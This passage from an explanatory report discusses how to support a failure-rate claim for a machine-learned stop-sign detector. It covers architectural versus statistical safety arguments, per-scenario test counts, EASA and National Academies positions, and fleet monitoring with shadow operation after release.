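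Some engineers would base the safety argument on the system's architecture rather than on test statistics. Christensen and colleagues write that statistical testing alone cannot satisfy EASA's objectives, because no finite test set can certify correctness over a complete input space. EASA does accept test results for LM-04, but other objectives require stable behavior throughout the ODD, and the criticism applies more strongly to those. Christensen and colleagues combine a network with a table of its errors. This solution can do without a failure rate only because they could check every input.

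Where engineers can't check every input, an architecture usually relies on redundancy or monitoring, and again someone must measure the benefit. In a 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson, which Daniels and Tudor recount, programs written by separate teams failed together much more often than expected. Hatton's later analysis of the data estimated that a majority vote among three versions reduced failures by a factor of five to nine. If each version had a probability of failure on demand of 10⁻³ and failed independently, the factor would be about 330.

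The National Academies stand between the two camps. They accept that verification has to rely on testing. They want error rates for every scenario, such as a right turn across a pedestrian crossing, with lower rates where an error would do more harm. But they don't consider current learned components good enough for safety-critical use, partly because the statistical methods behind them give too little weight to rare events. They call for components that keep a verified level of accuracy throughout the operating domain, and for systems that act cautiously when uncertain, for example by slowing down for an object they cannot identify.

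Testing each scenario separately prevents a good average from hiding a dangerous scenario, but it requires many more test cases. To show that the probability of failure on demand is at most 10⁻³ in each of 50 scenarios, with 95% confidence in all 50 results together, engineers need about 345,000 failure-free cases. Showing the same limit for only the average across scenarios takes 2,995. The scenario list also has to be complete.

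Most of the critics' objections concern whether the test conditions match the conditions of use and will continue to match them, which is the subject of premises 5 to 7 of the worked argument. These objections are good reasons to reject a failure rate stated without those premises, but weaker reasons to leave out the test result, since the other kinds of evidence do not show how often the detector misses a sign.

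### Monitoring after release

Some of the assumptions can be tested once the cars are on the road. EASA's conference paper suggests that authorities ask applicants how they will detect declining performance, changes in the data and unexpected behavior after deployment. For the stop-sign detector, engineers first need a way to notice misses. A car can compare the detector's reports with a map of known signs, or record that the detector first reported a sign at 25 meters when it should have reported it by 40 meters. Neither method reveals a miss if the sign is not on the map and the detector never reports it.

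Suppose the fleet passes 10,000 signs, which takes a hundred cars 20 hours of driving, and the claimed limit is 10⁻³. The engineers decide in advance how to interpret the number of misses:

- With 16 or more, they reject the claim. A detector that just met the limit would miss so many less than 5% of the time.
- With four or fewer, the 95% bound is at most 9.2 × 10⁻⁴, which confirms the claim for the conditions in which the cars drove.
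- With 5 to 15, they need more data.

A detector with a pfd of 3 × 10⁻³ would almost certainly fail this check. If the cars record only half of all misses, 16 recorded misses still refute the claim, but four support an upper limit no lower than 1.8 × 10⁻³. Monitoring can therefore refute a claim even if it leaves many misses unrecorded, but engineers need to know what share goes unrecorded to confirm one. They can estimate that share by having people label a random sample of drives.

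Repeating a check makes false alarms more likely. If the engineers repeat this check every month on new data, a detector exactly at the limit has a 45% chance of failing it at least once in a year. They can divide the 5% error allowance among the checks, but they would then react more slowly to a real problem.

They can also monitor individual premises. If at most 0.02% of signs appear in uncovered conditions, the fleet should meet no more than two such signs in 10,000 on average. Six or more would be strong evidence against the premise, even if the detector recognized all of them, so monitoring can give a warning before any failure occurs.

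Drivers and pedestrians bear the risk while this evidence accumulates. Developers can reduce that risk by running the detector without letting it control the car. An unsigned blog post, mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), reports that EASA's proposed Issue 03 would allow such "shadow operations" to gather real-world data. Even a hundred cars driving nonstop would need 250 days to confirm a claim as strict as a pfd of 10⁻⁶ at 95% confidence, because that takes about 3 million signs without a miss. A single miss among the first 50,000 signs, about four days of such driving, would be enough to reject the claim.

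When monitoring reveals a new kind of sign, the National Academies want developers to collect examples of it and retrain the detector, a process they call an outer loop. Retraining may correct the weakness, but the existing monitoring record covers only the old version. EASA's Issue 02 does not accept systems that keep learning in operation, so under its guidance each retrained model needs new evidence before release.
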